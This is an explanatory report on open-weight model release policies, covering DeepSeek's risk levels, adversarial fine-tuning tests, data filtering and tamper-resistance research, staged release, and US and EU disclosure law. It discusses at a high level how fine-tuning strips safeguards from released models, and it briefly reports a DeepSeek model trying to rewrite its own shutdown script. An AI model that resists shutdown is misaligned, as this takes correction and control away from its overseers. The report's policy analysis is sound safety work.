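| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | DeepSeek does not publish the weights unless its analysis shows a documented safety margin below the red lines. The ethics committee must approve. |

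A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the policy refers to red-line categories from a framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the safety organisation Concordia AI.

DeepSeek sets the level separately for each area because a model with ordinary overall scores could still be unusually good at, say, hacking. It also approves hosted and open release separately, so a model it offers through its website may not qualify for download.

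DeepSeek's rule for L2 is stricter than the simplest form of the marginal-risk argument. It requires extra analysis and the committee's approval even when a model only equals the best open one and so adds no new ability. This allows for some error in the comparison.

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), they come from management and from the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee may invite outside experts. DeepSeek requires the teams that evaluate models to be independent of those that manage releases, but the committee includes people from the teams that build and sell the models.

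The safety margin at L3 is harder to assess. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits. It has to record the margin internally but, as ChinaTechNews notes, does not commit to publishing the full analysis. Two experts could agree on a model's scores but disagree about whether the margin was big enough, and nobody outside the company would know. Meta's 75% cut-off for hacking tests is crude, but outsiders can check a score against it.

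DeepSeek addresses accumulation, at least on paper. According to a press account by 程 (2026), *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, DeepSeek records how severe and how likely each risk is, how uncertain the estimate is and why, what the model adds, and its cumulative contribution. If DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it will not go ahead with that release. It may then pause, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). Cumulative risk could therefore stop a release in principle, but the levels depend on comparisons with other models, and DeepSeek has given no figure at which the cumulative total becomes too high.

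### What "guardrail-free" leaves in place

For every model it plans to release openly, DeepSeek runs tests without the guardrails used in its hosted service. In a recent evaluation by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them.

However, guardrail-free evaluation, as press accounts of the policy describe it, is not adversarial fine-tuning. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛*, describes it as switching off the safety protections in the service layer and testing again. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) also describes testing without service-level safeguards. Neither mentions training the model to stop refusing or to become better at a dangerous task. DeepSeek's full internal framework may include such training, but the company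 has not clearly promised it.

Whether a test includes adversarial fine-tuning could decide a model's level. The untuned gpt-oss scored zero on questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them, with no outside filter involved. Under a test that removes only outside filters, a model like that could look weaker than every open rival and qualify as L1. After a few days of adversarial fine-tuning, it might turn out to belong in L2 or L3.

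Refusals can also distort the scores of competitors' closed models, because DeepSeek can test those models only as customers use them, with safeguards on. They may therefore score below their true ability, which makes it easier for a DeepSeek model to match them and be placed in L3. That error is on the cautious side. But if the DeepSeek model also refuses, its own score will be too low, which has the opposite effect, and it is hard to say which error is larger.

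DeepSeek's policy also favors safeguards that still work after release. DeepSeek would have to try removing its safeguards to find out which ones meet that standard.

### A scale that moves

The level DeepSeek assigns to an unchanged model can change when competitors release stronger ones. Suppose a model scores 60 on a hacking test, the strongest open model scores 58 and the best closed model scores 75. The model is L2, so DeepSeek has to analyse its red lines and get the committee's approval. If a competitor then releases an open model that scores 62, the DeepSeek model becomes L1 and those requirements no longer apply. Similarly, a model that scores 76 is L3 today but will become L2 once a closed model scores 80.

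The baseline for comparison can shift quickly. *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard (Lambert, 2026), lists the year's main open releases as GLM-5 in February, GLM-5.2 in June, Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in August. A developer that spent the summer testing a model could have faced three different baselines.

The first change is consistent with the marginal-risk argument, because withholding a weaker model protects fewer people once a stronger open model is available. But it also lets the least careful developer lower the requirements for everyone else. If one company publishes a dangerous model without testing it, its competitors can publish anything weaker as L1. DeepSeek could also lower its own requirements this way, because a model it releases after a difficult L2 decision may become the baseline for its next one.

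A model's level is also a poor guide to how dangerous it is. OpenAI rates Astra Critical in cybersecurity. If Astra is the best closed model in that area, a model slightly behind it would be L2 under DeepSeek's policy, even though it might be far above OpenAI's threshold for High. The level alone would not rule out release, so safety would depend on DeepSeek's red-line analysis.

### The dispute over open models and hacking

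The release of GLM-5.3 made this a practical question. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and it gave access only to a small group of trusted organisations. In August, anyone could download GLM-5.3. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the model produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. If both models had the same number of attempts, a difference of six could easily be due to chance. Anthropic warned about the risks of GLM-5.3 on September 29.

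Many people had argued that the delay between closed and open models would give society time to prepare. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* put the delay at about six months, long enough for closed developers to warn others and plan a response. In April, Nathan Lambert's *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, in the newsletter Interconnects, called a delay of 6 to 18 months a blessing because it let people monitor the frontier while open models continued to thrive. On the exploit test, the gap between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3 was less than five months.

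By late June, some observers thought it was too late to limit powerful hacking tools to well-meaning users. Uren (2026) agreed in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, which discussed a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. If attackers can already get these tools, each new release adds less only because earlier releases added so much, which is awkward for the marginal-risk argument.

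Supporters of open models emphasise their value for defence. In July, after an accidental attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Andrew Ng argued in The Batch's *when guardrails go wrong* that the incident showed how open models make cyber defence easier. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that the ability to find and exploit flaws comes from a whole system, including computing power, specialised software and some autonomy, rather than from any one model. It adds that small models built into expert systems might do similar work more cheaply, which it describes as especially promising for defenders.

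If that is right, publishing one more model may matter less than its scores suggest. But attackers can build systems too, and an open model that looks harmless in a simple test might be dangerous inside a good system. The baseline set by existing open models may therefore be higher than anyone has measured.

Critics reply that making the weights public removes an important protection for defenders. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that most proposed defences assume bad actors can't get the model, and that this assumption fails for anything people can download anonymously. Thinking Machines thinks open models could help defenders patch flaws first or help attackers exploit large numbers of unpatched systems, and considers the net effect uncertain.

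Both sides also have commercial interests. Ng accused closed developers of lobbying to hold back competitors. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi points out that Nvidia benefits when many companies train and run their own models because it sells the processors, and that Hugging Face's business depends on sharing models. These interests don't make either side's arguments wrong, but they are a reason to give more weight to what happened after GLM-5.3 came out.

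On October 6, more than a month after GLM-5.3 was released, Lambert pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Lambert also argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos itself had become public in April. In Lambert's view, there would have been more security incidents, but they would have looked like an acceleration rather than a sudden jump in risk.

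Within weeks, researchers had disclosed so many critical software flaws that people began calling the month "Black October". On October 30, Lambert (2026) reconsidered the claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* Lambert still largely stood by it, though nervously, but doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and difficult change in how the industry handles software. Lambert also gave more credit to the safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability without exaggerating it.

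The disagreement is partly about how much harm counts as a disaster. Lambert distinguishes between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure failing, and had seen evidence mainly of companies working harder. Lambert also cites a test in which the research organisation Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox. That is a serious flaw, but an attacker would still have to get people to visit the site, and finding a flaw is only one stage of an attack.

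The evidence from these months can't settle the question. A month without attributed attacks is weak evidence of safety, because attacks take time to prepare and investigators may never learn which model a hacker ran on a private machine. The large number of disclosures in October is also weak evidence against open models, because defenders make many such discoveries themselves and stronger hosted models were available at the same time. To estimate what GLM-5.3 added, researchers would need to know how many of the flaws people could not have found without it.

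Future releases will be easier to justify either way. GLM-5.3 is now part of the baseline, so a developer whose model is slightly worse than GLM-5.3 at hacking can truthfully say that it adds little to what people can already download. Under DeepSeek's policy, that model could be rated L1 for cyberattacks, even though in April Anthropic considered a model of roughly the same ability too dangerous for general release.

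## What can a developer do when the estimate comes out too high?

If adversarial fine-tuning suggests that a model is too dangerous to publish, the developer can try to make a safer version, open up access gradually, or keep the weights private. For a model well above the threshold, keeping the weights private is the only option that reliably works. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is the most promising way to make a safer version, but the best public evidence for it comes from small models and concerns only biology.

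The usual protections don't solve the problem, because filters and monitoring don't cover downloaded copies of the model, and further training can remove refusals. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard in any model. A developer can at best hope to make this so difficult or expensive that few people succeed.

### Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

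Knowledge that a model acquires in pretraining is hard to remove later, so a developer can filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data. An attacker who then removes the refusals gets a model that complies with dangerous requests but lacks the knowledge to fulfill them.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens, which are short pieces of text. One model's data was unfiltered, while the others' data excluded most of the biology relevant to weapons. They posted the first version of the study in August 2025, the same week OpenAI released gpt-oss.

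To find that material, the researchers compiled keywords from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of them. Under the stricter filter, they discarded every flagged document, which removed about 8% of the main training data and 9% of the higher-quality data for the final stage. Under the milder filter, they used a small classifier to check the flagged documents from the final stage and restored the harmless ones. The classifier needed less than 1% of the computing used for training.

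The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions about biological threats when they had to complete the answer without a list of options. The researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology.

They then tried to teach the models the missing material by training them on the 24,453 documents for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. (In each step, the model reads a small batch of text and its weights change slightly.) Scores rose but stayed well below those of the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps, and often within a few dozen.

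### How much protection is that?

As O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, 300 million tokens is not very much. It is about 0.06% of what the models read in their original training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the whole attack needed

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 operations

which is less than a day's work for one high-end processor. An attacker could easily afford to continue for much longer.

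Good training data is harder to get. The documents and the matching test questions came from an earlier project that cost more than $200,000, and dangerous material would probably take more expertise to assemble. The cost and expertise required could stop a novice working alone, but probably not the well-funded attacker OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss.

The attacker can also supply the knowledge when asking the question. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert would find hard to answer unaided but easy with a particular scientific abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. A second safeguard prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and abstracts together. OpenAI's simulated attack on gpt-oss similarly combined fine-tuning with a web browser.

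The study's keywords, attack and main test all came from the same collection of biology material, so its results are weaker evidence about dangerous knowledge that the keyword list missed. The models were also small, had no training in following instructions, and answered only multiple-choice questions. Thinking Machines, which is interested in filtering for its own models, warns that a more capable model might work out the missing knowledge by general reasoning.

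The attacks did raise the filtered model's scores, so Casper overstated the result in a University of Oxford announcement of the study, which quoted Casper as saying that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training attempts. In a post on the forum LessWrong, O'Brien (2026) worries that the paper painted "a too rosy picture" and says that filtering alone is not enough for open weights.

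O'Brien originally played down the attacks that supply documents, because anyone who can find the right document could read it without the model's help. This reasoning made more sense for chatbots than for agents that carry out work themselves. O'Brien can already code but reports that AI agents help enormously by running experiments around the clock. Similarly, an attacker who has all the facts might still benefit greatly from a model that can use them.

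### Why gpt-oss was still good at biology

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss seems to contradict the study. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the model's training data and halved several other biology collections, yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, whose data had not been cut in the same way. Wallace and colleagues concluded that filtering had produced no easy gains.

The simplest explanation is that halving a collection removes very few facts completely. If a fact appears in ten documents and a developer discards half of all documents at random, the chance that all ten disappear is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. O'Brien and colleagues discarded every document that their stricter filter flagged, which left the model much less to learn from.

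The comparison may also reveal little about the effect of removing some hazardous material entirely. OpenAI reused a filter from GPT-4o, an older model, so it may have applied a similar one to o4-mini. If it did, both models lacked the same material, and their similar scores don't show whether removing it helped.

The tests also differed. O'Brien and colleagues mainly measured whether a model knew particular facts, while several of OpenAI's tests involve finding out why a laboratory procedure went wrong. That depends more on general biology, which neither filter was meant to remove. gpt-oss also has about 17 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance* and extensive training in reasoning, so it may be better at filling the gaps that filtering leaves in its knowledge.

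The two findings are therefore compatible. Thinning out general biology seems to have little effect, while strictly removing a narrow subject can have a large one, at least in a small model. Neither study shows how well strict removal would work in a large reasoning model. To find out, a developer would have to train two such models that differed only in the filter. Casper and colleagues note that model cards often leave out how much data a developer filtered, which makes it hard to compare existing models.

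Filtering also comes too late for a model that has already failed its test. The developer would have to repeat the pretraining at great expense, and might not find out whether the filter was strong enough until the second run was over.

### Training the weights to resist tampering

A developer can instead try to make the finished weights resist further training. In one method, called circuit breaking, the developer trains the model so that its internal processing is scrambled when it deals with a dangerous subject. In another, a simulated attacker repeatedly tries to restore the dangerous ability during training, and the developer adjusts the weights to make these attempts less effective.

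These methods can look very good until someone fine-tunes the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that, before any fine-tuning, circuit breaking worked slightly better than filtering, as measured by multiple-choice questions about biological threats. Filtering resisted adversarial fine-tuning much better. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working even when the researchers trained the model on unrelated Wikipedia articles, so an ordinary user could remove the safeguard by accident.

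The researchers didn't test TAR, the best-known method that uses a simulated attacker, partly because it was expensive and delicate. Earlier evaluations had found that TAR held up poorly against fine-tuning and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

These failures probably occur because the knowledge remains in the weights. Circuit breaking makes it harder for the model to use that knowledge, so an attacker only has to reverse that change. After filtering, the attacker has to find the knowledge and teach it to the model.

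Circuit breaking still helped when combined with filtering. It stopped filtered models from using the scientific abstracts, and models with both protections withstood attacks better than models with either one alone. But the combination failed when the researchers fine-tuned the model and also gave it the abstracts.

Progress since then seems to have been slow. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues still listed tamper-resistant training among the open technical problems for open-weight models. That fall, O'Brien wrote that developers were only beginning to invest in filtering, the simplest approach, and had neglected the research needed for anything more robust. O'Brien thinks this research requires new scientific ideas and can't succeed just by scaling up known techniques. For now, a developer whose model is above a threshold can't count on tamper resistance to make it safe to publish.

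### Opening access in stages

A developer that is unsure about a model can widen access in stages, using what it learns from each one to decide on the next. Thinking Machines proposes starting with hosted access, then adding hosted fine-tuning and special access for vetted defenders and researchers, and finally releasing the weights if the evidence supports it. The order can vary, and the developer does not have to release the weights at the end.

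With hosted access, the developer can see what people ask for, how they try to get past the safeguards, and which abilities its own tests missed. But it sees only people willing to use a monitored service. A careful attacker may wait for the weights, so a few months of hosted use without incident is weak evidence that an open release would be safe. Hosted users also can't retrain the model, so their results don't show what it could do after retraining.

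Hosted fine-tuning partly fills that gap. Customers train the model on their own data while the weights stay on the provider's computers. The developer can find out whether harmless training weakens the safeguards or produces dangerous skills, as might happen when a biology start-up adapts a model. The provider can still monitor use and withdraw access. However, someone with a harmful purpose might disguise the training data or avoid the service, and the service lets people do more damage than they could with an ordinary hosted model. Thinking Machines sells a fine-tuning service called Tinker, so it also has a commercial interest in recommending this stage.

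Vetted defenders can use early access to find and fix flaws before attackers have the same model. Anthropic gave defenders this kind of access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Defenders may find a model more useful if they can fine-tune it. The winning team in a US government contest for automated cyber defence fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. Researchers with direct access to the weights can also study how easily the safeguards can be removed.

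The benefits of a head start depend on the type of risk. A software company can fix a flaw in days or weeks, though many of its customers will take longer to install the fix. Nobody can protect people against a virus that quickly, so a few months of early access would do much less to prepare for a biological threat. Giving trusted users early access also won't show how many untrustworthy people will use the model after release.

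Once the weights are public, the developer can learn how people really use and modify them, but it can no longer reverse the release.

Staged release works only if the developer is prepared to halt the release. On July 23, 2026, the British and American government AI institutes published a preliminary assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3. The model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations, according to the US standards agency NIST. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Moonshot published the weights four days later, according to the news site Forkast. That left defenders almost no time to act on the assessment.

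For the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot opened hosted access in late October and announced at the same time that it would release the weights by November 4, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that they were available by November 5. Less than two weeks of hosted use could have revealed an obvious problem. But if a developer fixes the publication date before the hosted stage begins, that stage is more a waiting period than a test.

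Thinking Machines has not settled what evidence should allow a model to move to the next stage, what should halt it, or how to measure whether society is ready. It also points out that slow stages have a drawback, because what defenders learn from one model can soon be out of date.

### Publishing a weaker version, or none

A developer can keep its best model private and publish a less capable one. Meta did this in October 2026, when it published Muse Spark Open but, as Kitson reports, kept the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary. The less capable model may be a smaller one, but size does not reliably indicate how dangerous a model is. Inkling-Small beat the larger Inkling on several programming tests, and a small model trained on a larger one's answers may pick up some of the larger model's dangerous skills. The developer therefore has to test the smaller model separately.

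Moonshot, for example, altered Kimi K3.1 Pro after noticing that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training. It traced the improvement to security material in two of the later training stages, removed that material from both, and kept the general programming tasks. To measure the effect, the company tested whether the model could turn recently disclosed flaws in real software into working attacks, with three tries at each. A version trained with the security material succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, and the version intended for release succeeded on 81.0% (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

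Few developers have published such a direct comparison, but it shows only a modest reduction. If the attempts are independent and the tasks equally difficult, the pass@k formula gives these success rates for a single attempt:

with the security material: 1 − (1 − 0.905)^(1/3) ≈ 0.54

without it: 1 − (1 − 0.81)^(1/3) ≈ 0.43

At that rate, the altered model would solve about 94% of the tasks in five attempts, more than the unaltered one solved in three. An attacker who can retry in private might therefore need only two extra attempts per task to make up for the alteration. The true number is probably higher, because real attempts are less independent than this calculation assumes and some tasks may be completely beyond the altered model.

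Filtering will probably help less here than in biology. Hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, and Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate the two. Moonshot also made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so filtering could not remove anything K3 had already learned. As Maier describes it, the comparison was between the two versions as Moonshot had trained them, so it does not show how quickly an attacker could train the missing skills back in.

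AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot justified the release by saying it aims not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights. The company says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. But under that principle, a developer could publish the most dangerous open model as long as some closed model was more capable.

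Withholding the weights avoids these uncertainties unless someone steals the weights. The developer can still offer the model as a hosted service with safeguards, though researchers and businesses then can't inspect it or run it themselves. The decision is also easy to revisit. Thinking Machines notes that a model held back today may become less risky as defences improve, and the developer can publish it then.

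### Lowering the determination

A developer should lower its determination only if the altered model stays below the threshold after a new round of adversarial fine-tuning. Meta requires safeguards to reduce a high-risk model's risk to moderate or lower before deployment, and DeepSeek prefers measures that still work after release. For an open-weight model, a developer can't know whether the safeguards meet either standard until someone has tried to undo them.

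Suppose the threshold is 50%. A model scores 45% as the developer intends to publish it and 60% after adversarial fine-tuning. The developer applies a safeguard that lowers the first score to 20% but the second only to 57%. The safeguard has barely reduced the danger, because fine-tuning still raises the model above the threshold. Circuit breaking had much the same problem. It did slightly better than filtering on one test, but lost that advantage when the researchers fine-tuned both models.

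The earlier fine-tuning result can't substitute for a new one, because it came from different weights. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, which was reasonable because its abilities were similar to those of the finished model. A developer can't assume that similarity after adding a safeguard meant to change the model's abilities. It also has to repeat the test if it continues training afterwards, since Kimi's hacking skills grew during the later stages of training.

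A convincing retest would have several features:

- The testers know what the developer changed and try specifically to reverse it. After filtering, for example, they should train the model on the missing material and also let it look things up.
- They spend as much on the attack as the assumed attacker could. If the score is still rising when they stop, they have not found its limit.
- They give the unaltered model the same training, so that they can tell how much difference the safeguard makes.
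- They test for abilities that the developer did not target, in case the filter was too narrow.
- The final score is far enough below the threshold to allow for chance and for methods the testers missed.

A developer that keeps adjusting and retesting a model until it passes could end up publishing one that is no safer than the first. Suppose it makes five altered versions, all truly above the threshold, and each has a 20% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. To guard against this, the developer can keep a set of questions for the final version only and report how many versions it tried.

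## What must a developer disclose before it publishes weights?

In California, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessment by the time it publishes the weights, but only for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The European Union has a lower threshold, 10^25 operations, and expects developers to give regulators much more detail. Neither law explicitly requires adversarial fine-tuning tests, although a voluntary EU code comes close to requiring them for open models. OpenAI's gpt-oss probably falls below both thresholds.

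### California's SB 53

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while giving public bodies the power to check their claims.

The text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), depends on three definitions:

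- A **frontier model** is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training and any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that the developer does later.
- A **frontier developer** is anyone who has trained such a model or started to.
- A **large frontier developer** is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

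The duty to report on a release applies only to frontier models. A company that counts as a large frontier developer because of its hosted models may therefore not have to report on a smaller model it publishes for download.

For models above the threshold, publishing the weights counts as deployment under SB 53, which defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Giving the weights to an outside tester does not count, because the definition excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model.

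A frontier developer has to publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report covers basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. A large frontier developer must also summarise:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk
- the results
- how far outside evaluators were involved
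- what else it did to follow its own safety framework

A model card that contains all this is enough to comply. The law does not set a minimum level of detail, so a developer might comply without giving any test scores or describing the attacker it had in mind. The developer can also remove material to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, as long as it explains what type of material it removed and why, and keeps the full version for five years.

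The timing rule is less clear when a developer releases a model in stages. Suppose it offers a model as a hosted service in March and publishes the same weights in September. By September the model is arguably neither new nor modified, so the developer might not need a second report, even though an attacker can now retrain the model. The rule's wording does not settle this, and a court could still require a second report. The developer's own framework has to describe how it decides when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures.

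### Which risks count in California?

SB 53 covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Its threshold for deaths and injuries is much lower than that of OpenAI's framework, which covers harm to thousands of people.

The incident must also be one in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes its developer's or user's control, or commits a cyberattack or certain other crimes with no meaningful human oversight. The definition therefore does not seem to cover an attack that a hacker directs personally after using an open model to find software flaws, however much damage it does. Much of the dispute over GLM-5.3 concerned that kind of use.

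Another exclusion covers information that the public can already get "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". If a model repeats a textbook's account of how a nerve agent affects the body, that output does not count as a catastrophic risk. A developer can't use this exclusion by showing that another foundation model gives the same answer. In this respect, California's baseline is closer to OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 than to DeepSeek's comparison with the strongest downloadable model.

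The exclusion also covers only information, so it would not apply to an agent that breaks into a network by itself. It probably wouldn't apply to much laboratory troubleshooting either, since no public source explains why a particular novice's experiment failed.

A developer could still cite existing open models by arguing that its release would not "materially contribute" to an attack if attackers already have an equally good model. The law does not define the phrase, so it is hard to tell whether this argument would work.

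### Misleading statements and broken promises

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. Neither rule applies to reasonable statements made in good faith.

Suppose the version a developer plans to publish scores zero on questions about biological weapons because it refuses to answer, while a fine-tuned copy scores above the danger threshold. If the developer cites the zero as evidence that the weights are safe and doesn't mention the copy, a prosecutor would have a good case that the statement is misleading. If the developer never made the copy, bad faith would be much harder to show. An honest estimate that turns out too low because the testers missed a method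 is probably also safe from prosecution.

A large frontier developer must also write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, and how it reviews these when deciding whether to deploy a model. The law lets the developer choose which tests to use.

But once a developer has promised a test, skipping it can break the law. OpenAI's and Meta's published frameworks have included fine-tuning tests for models whose weights the company may release. California could enforce such a promise for a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it would have no promise to enforce against a developer that never made one.

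Developers can also change their frameworks, and they have 30 days to publish a material change and the reason for it. On that wording, a developer could drop a test, publish the weights and explain the change a few weeks later, when many people may already have downloaded the model.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can bring a case. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish the basic report but faces no civil penalty under that clause if it doesn't.

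The protections for employees cover smaller models than the disclosure rules do. They apply to staff of frontier developers who work on these risks, and they cover catastrophic risk from any foundation model, with no minimum amount of training. A safety researcher at such a company could report a serious danger from a small open model to the Attorney General with legal protection, even though the company would not have to publish anything about the model.

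### The European Union

The EU AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the potential for large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced abilities. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A developer can try to show that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold. The rules apply to developers anywhere in the world who place a model on the EU market (text reproduced by Osborne Clarke, 2026).

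According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers of free and open-source models are exempt from much of the Act's documentation requirements only if the model poses no systemic risk. The exemption is limited because, although publishing a model's weights and architecture gives other companies much of the technical information that the documentation would provide, it does not show whether the model can help make a weapon. The Act's preamble also says that the rules may be harder to enforce after an open release, which makes early notice to the Commission especially valuable for these models.

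The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce the risks. It does not explain what adversarial testing must involve. Trying to trick a model with prompts and retraining it would both seem to qualify.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail in its chapter on safety and security, which is for developers of models with systemic risk. The code is voluntary, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies with the Act. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

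Signatories must finalise a safety framework at least two weeks before they place a model on the market. They must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, within five business days of finalising the framework. They must also complete a full risk assessment before release. If the risks are not acceptable, they must add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

They then describe the outcome in a Model Report. Among other things, it has to include:

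- a description of the model and how the developer expects people to use it
- a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin
- the conditions under which that argument would no longer hold
- the results of the evaluations, with samples of the model's answers
- the safeguards and their limitations
- reports from any outside evaluators

The second and third items are particularly relevant to open weights. Under the code, the safety margin should allow for abilities that testers failed to draw out, later improvements in what people can do with the model, and attackers getting around safeguards. OpenAI did not disclose its margin for gpt-oss, but a signatory with a similar model above the threshold would have to report its margin to the AI Office.

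The developer should normally give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office accepts that the developer is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days later, provided that the developer first sends a shorter one explaining why it decided to go ahead. For an open model, people could be retraining the weights for three weeks before regulators saw the complete results.

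The public may see much less, because signatories publish a summary of the report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can leave out sensitive details. In California, the summary is public from the start, but the developer doesn't automatically send the state a fuller version.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, and order a recall, though a recall can't remove copies that people have already downloaded. Amendments to the Act took effect in July. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they delay obligations for many high-risk AI systems and expand the AI Office's enforcement role.

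### How closely must the tests match a real attacker?

The EU code sets the clearest legal or quasi-legal standard for eliciting a model's abilities. Signatories must use state-of-the-art methods, such as fine-tuning, that minimise the chance of underestimating the model. Their elicitation must at least match what realistic attackers could do in the scenario under assessment.

A developer may be able to justify testing a hosted model without further training, but it is hard to see how a signatory could match a realistic attacker on an open-weight model without fine-tuning it.

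The code also requires safeguards to withstand adversarial pressure, including fine-tuning attacks, and to suit the way the developer plans to distribute the model. Refusal training alone would almost never meet that standard for a dangerous open model.

Even so, the code, like Meta's framework, does not specify how much fine-tuning is enough. Signatories have to describe their risk scenarios, so the AI Office can question a developer's choice of attacker, but it cannot hold developers to a fixed fine-tuning budget.

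### When someone else modifies the model

Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a person who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 operations, the threshold would be about 3.7 × 10^24 operations.

Almost no fine-tuning comes close. O'Brien and colleagues used about 300 million tokens when they tried to restore dangerous biology knowledge to their filtered models. Doing the same to a model that uses 41 billion parameters per token would take

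6 × 41 billion × 300 million ≈ 7.4 × 10^19

operations, or about 50,000 times less than the threshold. Someone could remove a model's refusals, add dangerous knowledge and post the result online without taking on any of the duties of a provider, although other laws might still apply to them.

A well-funded company could reach the threshold with a smaller model. A third of the training for gpt-oss-120b would take 700,000 processor-hours and cost $1.4 million at $2 an hour. The biology start-up in METR's example might spend that much. But if the original model has no systemic risk and the modified model's total training stays below 10^25 operations, the start-up would normally take on only the lighter duties for ordinary general-purpose models.

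California's law also seems to exclude most people who fine-tune downloaded models. A frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 computing operations, so fine-tuning a downloaded frontier model with little compute does not appear to qualify.

The original developer is therefore often the only one with a legal duty to consider what retraining could do. SB 53 does not state that duty explicitly, but it defines deployment to include making a model available for modification, so it would be odd for an assessment of deployment risk to ignore the modifications that deployment allows.

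### New York and Congress

New York's RAISE Act will add little for most open models when it takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* says the act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state and requires large developers to publish safety protocols. The governor signed amendments in March 2026 that make it cover the same models as California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the act also uses California's $500 million revenue threshold and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

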